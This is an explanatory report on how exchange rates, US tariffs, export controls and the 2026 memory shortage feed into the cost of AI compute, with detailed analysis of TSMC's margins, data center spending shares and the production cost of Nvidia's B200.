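# Exchange rates, tariffs and trade policy as drivers of AI compute costs

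## What makes up the price of AI compute, and where tariffs and currencies enter

Compute is the calculation available for training or running AI models. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. AI companies get compute by building data centers or renting time in someone else's, and either way most of the money goes to accelerators, the chips built for AI calculation, and the servers that hold them. Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the accelerator market, designs its chips but owns no chip factories. Companies in Taiwan make most of the processors, companies in South Korea make much of the memory, and contract manufacturers in Taiwan and Mexico assemble the servers. Data centers in the United States therefore use mostly imported computing equipment, so exchange rates and tariffs affect the price of compute.

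### From the wafer to the data center

An accelerator starts at a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names two foundries, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, as makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processors. The report states that Nvidia's sales and its arrangements with outside manufacturers, which include the foundries, both "provide for pricing and payment in United States dollars". TSMC, the largest foundry, pays its Taiwanese staff and suppliers in Taiwan dollars, so its profit margin shrinks when that currency rises against the US dollar.

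The next step, advanced packaging, joins processor dies and memory into one accelerator. Nvidia uses a TSMC technique called CoWoS. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. Nvidia buys memory itself, from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung. Memory makers also normally quote in dollars, but their costs are in several currencies. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for a share sale in the United States, shows that the company keeps its accounts in won and is building its new HBM plants mainly in Korea. It buys most of its raw materials in Korea, Japan and the United States, and its key machines come from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. On March 31, 2026, a dollar bought 1,523.5 won. If the won strengthened to 1,400 per dollar, each dollar of sales would bring in 8 percent fewer won, while the company's Korean wage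 bill would not change.

The United States has charged no duty up to this point because nothing has entered the country. A memory stack typically goes from Korea to Taiwan and reaches the United States later as part of another product. The Asia Business Daily's *Variables Impacting Continued HBM Sales Growth* reported in 2025 that about 60 percent of SK hynix's AI-related sales were linked to US clients, but the company shipped relatively little directly to the United States.

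Nvidia uses contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing. It delivers complete racks, parts of racks or single modules, and its direct customers include server makers as well as cloud companies. So a hyperscaler, one of the few cloud companies that build the largest data centers, often pays a server maker, which then pays Nvidia. The assembler pays wages in Taiwan dollars or Mexican pesos, but its biggest cost by far is components priced in US dollars, and it sells in US dollars too.

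Customs duty is charged when the finished server enters the US. The importer, which may be the server maker or the cloud company, normally owes a percentage of the goods' declared value, which includes every earlier cost, from the wafer and memory to the assembly work and Nvidia's profit. Servers made up roughly 72 percent of the value of US imports of GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator) in 2025, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Taiwan supplied $86 billion of servers that year and Mexico $80 billion. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, cites census figures that put imports at more than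 95 percent of US servers. A duty on loose chips alone would miss most of this trade, so a tariff order's effect depends heavily on whether it also covers products that contain chips.

Some chips cross the US border twice, once on their own and again inside a server after assembly abroad. CCIA assumes in its calculations that the government would not charge a tariff on them both times.

### Where the money goes

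The effect of a duty on servers depends on their share of data center spending, and published estimates of that share differ. CSIS uses figures from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose *The data center dividend* forecasts $6.7 trillion in data center capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) worldwide from 2025 to 2030, including $3.5 trillion, or 52 percent, for servers. CCIA uses figures from the market research firm IoT Analytics, which found $290 billion of spending in 2024, with 61 percent going to servers and 78 percent to all IT equipment, including servers.

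| Share of data center spending | McKinsey, 2025–2030 forecast | IoT Analytics, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 52% | 61% |
| Storage | 12% | 6.5% |
| Networking | 1.5% | 10% |
| Electrical and cooling equipment, other facility systems | 12% | 12% |
| Power generation | 6% | no separate figure |
| Labor, building and land | 15% | no separate figure |
| Other | none | about 10% |

Much of the gap in the first row seems to come from what each firm counts as part of a data center. McKinsey includes construction labor, land and power generation, which together are worth about $1.1 trillion. Without them, the total is $5.6 trillion and servers make up 62 or 63 percent of it, very close to the IoT Analytics figure. The match may be partly luck, since IoT Analytics does not say what its "other" category includes and its server share is inconsistent. It gives 61 percent in one place and 63 in another,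 and its $204 billion figure for the server market would be 70 percent of its total.

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* counts fiber and cable as networking, while IoT Analytics counts routers, switches and firewalls. CSIS treats McKinsey's 1.5 percent as networking equipment, which it probably is not, so the chips inside switches are either in the server figure or missing from the count. McKinsey's split for AI data centers alone is coarser but broadly agrees with the other estimates. It assigns 60 percent to chips and computing hardware, 25 percent to power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15 percent to land and construction.

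Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, built a third estimate from the bottom up. It modeled a data center with one gigawatt of IT equipment, owned by a US hyperscaler and filled only with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 servers, using hardware prices from industry analysts and building costs from a construction index. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. The group's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a higher capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68 percent, is IT hardware. Electricity, water and staff, which the operator pays for at home and in dollars, cost little compared with the equipment. Spread over the life of the assets, the modeled data center costs about $8.5 billion a year. That would rise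 to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasted only three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven, so the assumed server life can affect the yearly cost as much as a large tariff.

CSIS also estimates that about 54 cents of every dollar spent on a data center goes to semiconductors. The steps are short. Chips account for roughly 81 percent of a server's value in a traditional data center and up to 87 percent in one built for AI. Nearly 80 percent of the planned spending is for the AI kind, which gives an average of about 86 percent. Servers are 52 percent of the total, and 86 percent of 52 is about 45 cents. Storage is 12 percent of the total, and CSIS takes 80 percent of that to be chips, which adds a little over 9 cents. (The brief describes the 45 percent as a share of server costs, but the arithmetic only works as a share of the whole data center.)

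The figure is rough but probably not far off. The storage part looks high, since IoT Analytics reports that hard disks, which contain few chips, remain the preferred medium for bulk data. But the same calculation with IoT Analytics' shares gives about 58 cents, not counting any chips in networking gear. Electronics360's *SIA: AI data center chips could hit $1.2 trillion by 2029* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association and Deloitte also arrive at more than half of capital expenditure. These sources have interests in the matter, since the Semiconductor Industry Association represents chip companies and CCIA, which opposes the wider chip tariff, paid for the CSIS brief.

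The buyer pays those 54 cents for chips that cost much less to make. Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product) of 71.1 percent for the year to January 2026, so direct costs such as wafers, memory, packaging and assembly took 28.9 cents of each dollar of its revenue. Bernstein analysts quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* estimate that foundries and memory makers each collect only 3 to 4 percent of a data center's capital cost, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt, though higher memory prices would raise that figure. A currency move in Taiwan affects only that small share of the bill, much less than a US duty on servers, which applies to half or more.

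### From a shock to a cost

Dollar invoicing means setting and paying prices in US dollars even when neither party uses the dollar at home, as when a Korean memory maker sells to a Taiwanese server company. It delays the effect of exchange rates. If the Taiwan dollar rises, the contract's dollar price for wafers stays the same and TSMC receives less in its own currency. The buyer pays more only if TSMC negotiates a higher price later. Nvidia lists among its risks that a weaker US dollar could lead suppliers to raise their manufacturing costs. A stronger dollar makes Nvidia's products more expensive for customers who earn in other currencies. Nvidia's direct exposure to exchange rates is small. A 10 percent rise in the dollar would have cost it $180 million on contracts that hedge its foreign expenses, against $215.9 billion of revenue, and cheaper foreign expenses should offset the loss.

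Pass-through is the share of a cost change that reaches the buyer's price, and the seller absorbs the rest. CCIA assumes that pass-through of a chip tariff would approach 100 percent, because supply is highly concentrated and buyers have no domestic alternative. But Nvidia writes in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of the same annual filing, that its pricing "generally does not fluctuate with short-term changes in our costs". A seller that keeps 71 cents of each dollar can absorb a higher wafer price, or may hold its own price because buyers were already paying as much as they would. A contract assembler's margin is too thin for that. CCIA's assumption is therefore more plausible for a duty that an assembler or a cloud company pays at the border than for a rise in foundry prices, though Nvidia could share the cost of the duty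 by cutting its price.

Prices can also rise by more than 100 percent of a cost increase. If Nvidia kept its margin at 71.1 percent, one extra dollar of production cost would raise its price by about $3.50.

These pieces fit into one formula:

**cost change = share of spending affected × size of the shock × pass-through**

Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on a data center, half of it on imported servers. A new 10 percent duty covers all of those servers, and the sellers absorb a fifth of it, so pass-through is 80 percent. The cost then rises by 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4 percent, which is $400 million. If the budget cannot grow, the company can build about 4 percent less. CCIA used the same kind of multiplication to estimate that a tariff the government has not imposed would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on data center spending.

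The first term is the easiest to get wrong, because it has to be the value at the point where the shock occurs. On Bernstein's numbers, a 10 percent rise in foundry prices applies to 3 or 4 cents of each dollar spent on a data center, not to the full 54 cents that go to semiconductors. With full pass-through, it would raise the cost of the data center by 0.3 to 0.4 percent.

### Tariffs and bans

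US tariffs on this equipment can have several legal bases. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president put duties on a product if the Commerce Department finds that importing it threatens national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows duties on another economy's goods in response to its trade practices. For its 2025 tariffs on goods from most countries, the Trump administration invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers economic transactions during a declared national emergency.

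Section 232 is the tariff authority that affects the most parts of a data center, but the duties in force under it mostly exclude computing hardware. The duties on steel, aluminum and copper raise the cost of the building and some cooling equipment, but CSIS notes that they have explicitly excluded GPU boards and server racks since April 2026. A 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips, in force since January 2026, exempts chips for use in US data centers. A wider chip tariff without that exemption remains possible, and CSIS and CCIA have modeled one.

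All of these measures change the price of a chip, but a buyer willing to pay it can still get one. An export ban, a quota or a refused license instead limits the quantity, so buyers cannot lawfully get more at any price. The formula does not cover these limits because they have no percentage to pass through. Buyers face a shortage or have to use a different, usually worse chip.

Export controls and tariffs have both affected Nvidia's trade with China. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for exports to China of the H20, a chip that complied with earlier export limits. Demand fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Licenses granted in August 2025 led to only about $60 million in sales. In February 2026 the government licensed small shipments of the H200, a more powerful chip, on condition that each one first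 pass through the United States for inspection. The chips incur the 25 percent duty on entry, and Nvidia warned that it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of it. When Nvidia filed its report that month, it had earned nothing from the H200 license and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

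## The Taiwan dollar's rise in 2025 and the price of chip manufacturing

From January to late April 2025, a US dollar bought between 32.5 and 33 Taiwan dollars (NT$), the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In early July it briefly bought fewer than 29, according to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. The stronger Taiwan dollar raised TSMC's cost of producing each wafer in US dollars, the currency its customers pay in. The company could accept a lower margin, find savings or charge more.

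### The surge of May 2025

Much of the rise came on Friday, May 2, and Monday, May 5. The Taipei Times (2025) put the two-day gain at 6.21 percent. *Taiwan dollar surges; Hong Kong intervenes to defend peg* (The Nation, 2025) put it at 8 percent, perhaps measuring to the peak instead of the close. Traders complained that nobody would buy the US dollars that insurers, exporters and investors suddenly wanted to sell.

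A rumor circulated that Taiwan would let its currency rise in return for lower US tariffs. President Lai Ching-te blamed market speculation about the tariff talks for the rush to sell US dollars. The central bank's governor, Yang Chin-long, denied that Washington had asked for a stronger currency and pointed out that the bank had not attended the talks (Newsquawk, *Taiwan Central Bank says the US did not ask the TWD to*, 2025). Yang attributed the rise to foreign money flowing into Taiwanese shares and to companies' expectations that the currency would rise. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because exporters holding US dollars will want to sell them before they lose value.

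Hedging by Taiwan's life insurers probably also helped push the Taiwan dollar up. The insurers owe their policyholders Taiwan dollars but keep much of their money in US dollar securities. They can hedge with contracts to sell US dollars later at a fixed rate, and the banks that take the other side usually sell US dollars right away to cover their own risk. Hedging had become expensive, and insurers were doing less of it. Société Générale analysts quoted by IFR, a financial news service, estimated that the hedged share of the insurers' foreign holdings fell from more than 75 percent in 2016 to 65 percent. When the US dollar weakened in April 2025, the insurers had large unhedged holdings and a strong reason to reduce them.

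The evidence for this is indirect. *US dollar's slide in April 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, attributes an important part of the dollar's weakness in April and May to hedging by investors outside the United States. It suggests that these investors were in Asia, because the dollar fell most during Asian trading hours in April. Traders quoted in *Taiwan turmoil*, an article on Risk.net, disagreed about how active the insurers had been. They also blamed foreign speculators, the unwinding of carry trades (borrowing in a low-interest currency to invest in another) and the central bank's failure to step in.

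AI may have contributed to the currency's rise through trade. Fortune (2025) reported that Khoon Goh, head of Asia research at the bank ANZ, told clients that record trade surpluses, share purchases and insurers' hedging were pushing the currency up. Exporters of chips and servers earn US dollars and convert some of them into Taiwan dollars to pay staff and suppliers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, links AI exports to a current-account surplus close to 20 percent of Taiwan's GDP. A boom in demand for compute can therefore, in principle, raise the cost of making it. The Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan), however, considers trade a minor influence. Replying to articles in The Economist that called the currency undervalued, it argued that financial transactions now account for most supply and demand in the currency market.

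Events in the second half of 2025 support the central bank's view. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that foreign institutions sold Taiwanese shares and took the money out of the country, and that the Taiwan dollar fell from about 29 to about 31.5 per US dollar even as the stock market hit record highs. The currency gained only 4.27 percent over the whole year.

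The central bank also slowed the rise by buying foreign currency. It bought a net $13.25 billion in the first half of the year, mostly in May, but the US dollar lost 9.63 percent against the Taiwan dollar in those six months, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Net purchases for the full year were only $7.69 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Central bank reports 2025 net forex purchases of US$7.69 billion* (2026), so the bank must have sold a net $5.6 billion or so in the second half.

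### What the rise cost TSMC

On July 17, 2025, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that nearly all of the company's revenue is in US dollars, while about 75 percent of its cost of goods sold is in Taiwan dollars (TSMC transcript, *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). Each 1 percent rise in the Taiwan dollar reduces revenue by 1 percent in Taiwan dollars, the currency of TSMC's accounts, and lowers gross margin by about 0.4 percentage points.

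The fall in reported revenue comes only from translating US dollars into Taiwan dollars, but the fall in gross margin is a real loss of profitability. The average exchange rate fell 5.6 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025, from 32.88 to 31.05 Taiwan dollars per US dollar, and Huang estimated that this reduced gross margin by about 2.2 percentage points.

But the margin slipped only from 58.8 percent to 58.6 percent, even though new factories abroad took off roughly another percentage point. Fuller factories and lower costs must therefore have added about 3 points. Demand was also strong enough that sales still grew 11.3 percent from the previous quarter in Taiwan dollars, compared with 17.8 percent in US dollars.

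Huang forecast a gross margin of 55.5 to 57.5 percent for the third quarter, assuming an exchange rate of 29, which would have taken another 2.6 points off the margin. The rate actually averaged 29.91, and the margin was 59.5 percent. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of the October call on a Taiwanese investment site, shows that TSMC attributed the good result mainly to the exchange rate. By the company's rule, the gap between 29 and 29.91 added about 1.3 points. The margin was 3 points above the middle of the forecast, so more than half of the difference came from something else, such as the cost savings that TSMC also mentioned.

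### Why TSMC's figure is higher than the simple calculation

A rough version of the rule needs only the two facts that Huang gave, the gross margin and the share of costs in Taiwan dollars:

**margin points lost per 1 percent appreciation = production cost as a share of revenue × 75 percent**

At a gross margin of 58.6 percent, production costs are 41.4 cents of each dollar of revenue, and about 31 of those cents are in Taiwan dollars. If the Taiwan dollar rises by 1 percent, costs increase by 0.31 cents and the margin falls by 0.31 points. At the 66.4 percent margin TSMC reported for the third quarter of 2026, the same rise lowers the margin by 0.25 points, because costs are only 33.6 cents of each dollar.

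TSMC's 0.4 is almost 30 percent higher than the 0.31 that the formula gives for mid-2025. Huang did not show how the company calculated its figure, which may be an old rule of thumb. On the same call, he recalled "the old days" when TSMC's average margin was about 50 percent. At that margin, the formula gives 0.375, which rounds to 0.4.

Accounting timing could also explain the difference, and it fits the 2025 numbers better. TSMC keeps its books in Taiwan dollars. When it buys a chemical in US dollars, it normally records the cost at the exchange rate at the time, and that cost stays in inventory until the company sells the finished wafer. TSMC had 76 days of inventory in the second quarter of 2025, so much of the quarter's recorded cost dated from before the currency's jump. Revenue in Taiwan dollars fell immediately with the exchange rate, but those recorded costs did not change. If nearly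 all costs are fixed in Taiwan dollars for the first few months, the 75 percent drops out of the formula, which then gives 0.41.

On that reading, part of the loss is temporary, because cheaper imported materials reach the cost of sales after a few months and the sensitivity falls toward 0.31. Savings on machinery take much longer to show up in costs. TSMC spent $9.6 billion on capital expenditure that quarter, or about NT$298 billion at the average rate. At the first quarter's rate, the same spending would have been about NT$316 billion. To the extent that TSMC buys its equipment in US dollars, a stronger Taiwan dollar lowers its depreciation charges for years afterward.

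### What a 10 percent rise would do to wafer prices

Suppose the Taiwan dollar gains 10 percent, close to its full rise in spring 2025, so that a US dollar buys NT$29.1 instead of NT$32. Before the rise, TSMC sold a batch of wafers for $100 and spent $41.40 making it, of which $31.05 was paid in Taiwan dollars. That part now costs about $34.16, while the other $10.35 doesn't change, so the total cost rises 7.5 percent to about $44.50. The price TSMC then needs to charge depends on what it wants to protect, such as its profit margin.

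| TSMC's aim | New price | Gross profit in US dollars | Gross margin | Gross profit in Taiwan dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price | $100.00 | $55.50 | 55.5% | down 14% |
| Keep gross profit in US dollars | $103.10 | $58.60 | 56.8% | down 9% |
| Keep the margin percentage | $107.50 | $63.00 | 58.6% | down 2% |
| Keep gross profit in Taiwan dollars | $109.00 | $64.50 | 59.2% | no change |

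Keeping the margin percentage requires a 7.5 percent price increase whatever the margin was, because price and cost have to grow at the same rate. Keeping the US dollar profit requires only enough to cover the extra cost, about 3 percent here and 2.5 percent at the margins of late 2026. A company that raised its prices by 7.5 percent would therefore earn more US dollars than before on the same wafers, though that figure can seem the natural one because investors usually discuss the margin percentage. TSMC reports its profit and pays its dividends in Taiwan dollars, and protecting those would require an increase of as much as 9 percent.

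Even a 7.5 percent increase would add only 0.2 to 0.3 percent to the buyer's bill for a data center, based on the Bernstein analysts' estimate of the foundries' share and before any markup by Nvidia.

### What research on dollar pricing predicts

*Currency Choice and Exchange Rate Pass-Through* (Gopinath, Itskhoki and Rigobon, 2010) measured how much of an exchange rate movement is passed through to US import prices, using records of individual prices and the currencies in which they were set. It included only goods whose prices had changed, to exclude the effect of prices that sellers had not yet revised. Pass-through averaged 25 percent for goods priced in US dollars and 95 percent for goods priced in other currencies.

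The size of that gap suggests that the invoice currency matters. In their model, companies choose the currency based on how they want their prices to move. An exporter that wants a steady dollar price, perhaps because its rivals price in dollars or it buys its materials in dollars, invoices in dollars, while one that wants its price to follow its domestic costs invoices in its home currency. Dollar invoicing is therefore partly a sign of low pass-through as well as a cause of it.

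Gopinath, Boz, Casas and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to world trade in *Dominant Currency Paradigm*. In their model, exporters set prices in one dominant currency, usually the US dollar, take their competitors' prices into account and use imported inputs. Using data on more than 2,500 pairs of countries, they found that the US dollar's value predicted import prices much better than the exchange rate between the two trading partners. The effect was stronger for countries with a larger share of imports invoiced in dollars.

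With 25 percent pass-through, a 10 percent rise in the Taiwan dollar would raise TSMC's prices by 2.5 percent. This is close to the increase needed to protect its US dollar profit, though there is no reason in the research to expect the two to match.

TSMC resembles these exporters in invoicing in dollars and paying about a quarter of its production costs in foreign currencies. But it should have less reason than most to hold its prices steady, because the other three quarters of its costs are local and it has few serious rivals in the most advanced processes who could undercut it. Focus Taiwan's *Higher competitiveness offsets stronger Taiwan dollar's strength* (2025) reported a related argument from Taiwan's central bank, which said in June 2025 that the improved competitiveness of Taiwanese exporters, particularly in semiconductors, had offset the stronger currency. TSMC could probably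 pass on more than 25 percent if it wanted to, so an average across thousands of ordinary imports is a weak guide to what it will do.

### What TSMC did with its prices

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so the best evidence is what its executives told analysts and how its margin changed. The subject came up repeatedly on the July 2025 call. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025) covers the question session, in which Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley put the combined currency losses for the second and third quarters at about 4.4 percentage points of margin and asked whether 2026 wafer prices would take them into account. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the impact "huge" and replied, "We are working on it," but he did not promise an increase or give a figure.

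Brett Simpson of Arete Research then asked how far TSMC could raise prices to offset the stronger currency and the higher cost of its overseas factories. Huang replied that price was only one of six factors in the company's profitability, along with technology development, capacity utilization, cost reduction, the mix of technologies it sells and the exchange rate. He recalled that TSMC had relied on the other factors when the exchange rate was unfavorable a few years earlier, and had still met its margin targets.

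Wei was much more direct about scarcity. When Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked about the shortage of 3-nanometer (N3) capacity, Wei answered that "we have to sell our value because we're tight in N3 capacity". TSMC often refers to charging more as selling or earning its value. Wei expected the shortage to last a couple of years and said the older 5-nanometer lines were also very tight. Another analyst asked whether customers were bringing orders forward to avoid higher prices in 2026. Wei had seen no sign of it and doubted that they could, since a 3-nanometer wafer takes about four months to make and the schedule was already full.

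On this evidence, TSMC gave scarcity as a reason to charge more and left open whether the currency was another. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice, because a shortage would also allow a company to pass a currency loss on to its customers.

TSMC's average wafer price also rises as customers move to newer, more expensive processes. Wei reminded Lu that nobody should expect a 2-nanometer wafer to cost the same as a 3-nanometer one. The 2-nanometer process brought in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and 3-nanometer's share had grown to 33 percent from 24 percent in the second quarter of 2025. This shift would have raised the average price even if TSMC had kept the price of each process unchanged.

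### Margins after the currency fell back

By 2026 the Taiwan dollar had lost much of its gain, and TSMC's margins were far higher than before the surge. The 2026 exchange rates in this table are TSMC's revenue in Taiwan dollars divided by its revenue in US dollars. For the second quarter, TSMC (2026) reported NT$1,270.38 billion and $40.20 billion, which gives NT$31.60 per US dollar. The first-quarter rate must have been almost the same, because revenue grew by 12.0 percent in both currencies from the first quarter to the second.

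| Quarter | NT$ per US dollar, 2025 | Gross margin, 2025 | NT$ per US dollar, 2026 | Gross margin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.88 | 58.8% | about 31.6 | 66.2% |
| Second | 31.05 | 58.6% | 31.60 | 67.7% |
| Third | 29.91 | 59.5% | 31.98 | 66.4% |

The clearest comparison is between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. The Taiwan dollar was about 4 percent stronger in the later quarter, which should have lowered TSMC's margin by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on whether one uses the formula or the company's rule, but the margin rose by 7.4 points.

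The exchange rate helped TSMC's margin between the third quarters. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reported that revenue grew 50.9 percent in Taiwan dollars but 41.2 percent in US dollars, with currency movements accounting for the gap. The weaker Taiwan dollar would have added 2 to 3 points to the margin, which rose by 6.9 points, so most of the improvement must have another explanation.

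TSMC's explanations for 2026 are mostly about production. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang attributed the second-quarter increase primarily to cost improvements and fuller factories. The following quarter's decline came mainly from the early production of 2-nanometer chips, which earn less at first, according to the October call transcript in Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会* (2026). Neither explanation includes higher wafer prices. Higher prices may still have helped, since explanations of quarter-to-quarter changes can easily leave out an increase that took effect at the start of the year.

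If TSMC did raise prices for 2026, the currency was probably not the main reason. The company was already assuming a rate of 30.6 in October 2025, and the rate moved back toward 32 over the following months. The currency loss that a price increase would have offset was therefore shrinking, while the shortage of advanced capacity continued.

The higher margin also means TSMC could absorb a much larger shock than the one in 2025. Huang described a gross margin of "53% and higher" as achievable over the long term even at that summer's exchange rate. If TSMC's US dollar prices and everything else stayed the same, the Taiwan dollar would have to rise by about 53 percent, to roughly 21 per US dollar, to cut the margin from 66.4 percent to 53 percent under the formula. Under TSMC's rule, in which the margin falls more for a given rise in the currency, a rise of about a third would be enough.

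## Memory, packaging and accelerator prices in the shortage of 2026

Computer memory prices began to rise while the Taiwan dollar was losing its earlier gains. Ordinary server memory was on course to almost quadruple in price during 2026. The price of HBM, the memory used in accelerators, rose little or even fell that year because buyers had agreed on prices in advance, but forecasters expected a large increase in 2027. HBM is also the most expensive part of an accelerator, costing much more than anything TSMC supplies.

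### What it costs to make one accelerator

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of a widely used Nvidia accelerator. The last line before the total is the remainder after subtracting the four costs that Epoch AI lists.

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| HBM (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 45% |
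| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

The B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is about 82 percent.

The figure for the processor dies is easy to check. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60 percent of the dies on it work. Roughly 64 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so about 38 work, and a pair costs just under $900. The packaging figure is less certain because no one publishes the price. Epoch AI estimated TSMC's packaging revenue, assigned part of it to Nvidia and divided that part by the number of chips.

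The loss from failed packages is also uncertain, with a range of $420 to $1,700. When a package fails its final test, the dies and memory inside it cannot be recovered. If one package in five fails, the $3,800 cost of each failed package is spread over four good ones, adding $950 to each. More than three-quarters of that is wasted memory. Counting the waste, HBM accounts for about 57 percent of the cost of a B200.

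Nvidia's company-wide margin is lower than 82 percent, partly because it sells most of these chips inside larger systems, where the other components probably earn less. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a copy of the company's press release, gives a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. The margin was up from 71.1 percent in the year to January 2026 despite soaring memory prices, although the write-off of H20 chips had lowered the earlier figure by about 2 points.

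### What a 10 percent increase would do

The next table shows the effect of raising one cost at a time by 10 percent, starting from a price of $35,000. Each cost includes the share wasted in failed packages.

| Cost that rises 10% | Added cost per B200 | Price rise if Nvidia passes on only the added cost | Price rise if Nvidia keeps its margin percentage | Margin if the price stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
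| Wafers | $115 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 81.4% |
| Packaging | $110 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 81.4% |
| HBM | $365 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| All three | $590 | 1.7% | 9.2% | 80.0% |

The third column shows full pass-through. The fourth is much higher because it includes Nvidia's usual markup on the added cost.

Nvidia could easily absorb any of these increases. HBM prices would have to rise about 64 percent to bring its margin on a $35,000 B200 down to 75 percent.

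Memory is also becoming a larger part of the cost. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on parts for their AI chips. HBM's share of that spending grew from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 percent to 15 percent. Under the worst combination of errors that Epoch AI considered, memory's share at the end of 2025 could have been as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent. Memory's share has grown because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, 50 percent more than the B200.

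### From scarce packaging to scarce memory

Packaging was the tighter constraint until early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows the same four designers taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output at that time. Their share fell to 80–85 percent after TSMC expanded.

HBM became scarce as packaging became easier to get. Growing American demand absorbed nearly the whole supply in the second half of 2025, more than offsetting the HBM that US export controls had freed up by cutting off Chinese buyers. By May 2026 all three manufacturers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix.

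Processor wafers were easier to obtain because the four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced capacity and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. AI companies that need HBM can only outbid one another.

### Ordinary memory in 2026

HBM is a specialized form of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. The same companies make both, partly on the same production lines. According to TrendForce, which surveys the contract prices that large buyers pay for ordinary DRAM, those prices rose fastest in early 2026.

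| Quarter | Change in ordinary DRAM contract prices from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | up 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | up 93–98% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | up 58–63% (forecast in June) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | up 13–18% (estimate in October) |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | up 10–15% (forecast in December) |

The 2025 figure comes from Evertiq (2026), an electronics news site that reports TrendForce's surveys. The next two come from TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), and the last two from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

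Multiplying the midpoints for 2026 gives a price about 4.1 times its level at the end of 2025. For server memory alone, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts a rise of about 270 percent over the year, to 3.7 times the starting price, after a 64 percent rise in the second half of 2025. Together, the two increases would bring the price to about six times its level eighteen months earlier.

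The widely circulated figure of a 90 percent rise in memory prices in the first quarter appears in *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth*, which argues against wider chip tariffs and was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF names no source for it, but two published estimates could be the origin. On February 2, 2026, TrendForce (2026) raised its forecast for the quarter from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent. ICTbusiness' *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90 Percent From 4Q25* (2026) reported an estimate of 80 to 90 percent from the research firm Counterpoint, which found that one common 64-gigabyte server module had gone from $450 to more than $900. Both estimates appeared before the quarter ended. TrendForce's later survey found a slightly larger increase than either, so ITIF's figure is sound if it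 refers to contract prices for ordinary DRAM, but it doesn't apply to HBM.

### Why memory became scarce

The shortage began with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Jishnu and Ansari (2026) describe in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* how Samsung, SK hynix and Micron moved production lines to HBM, leaving less capacity for everything else.

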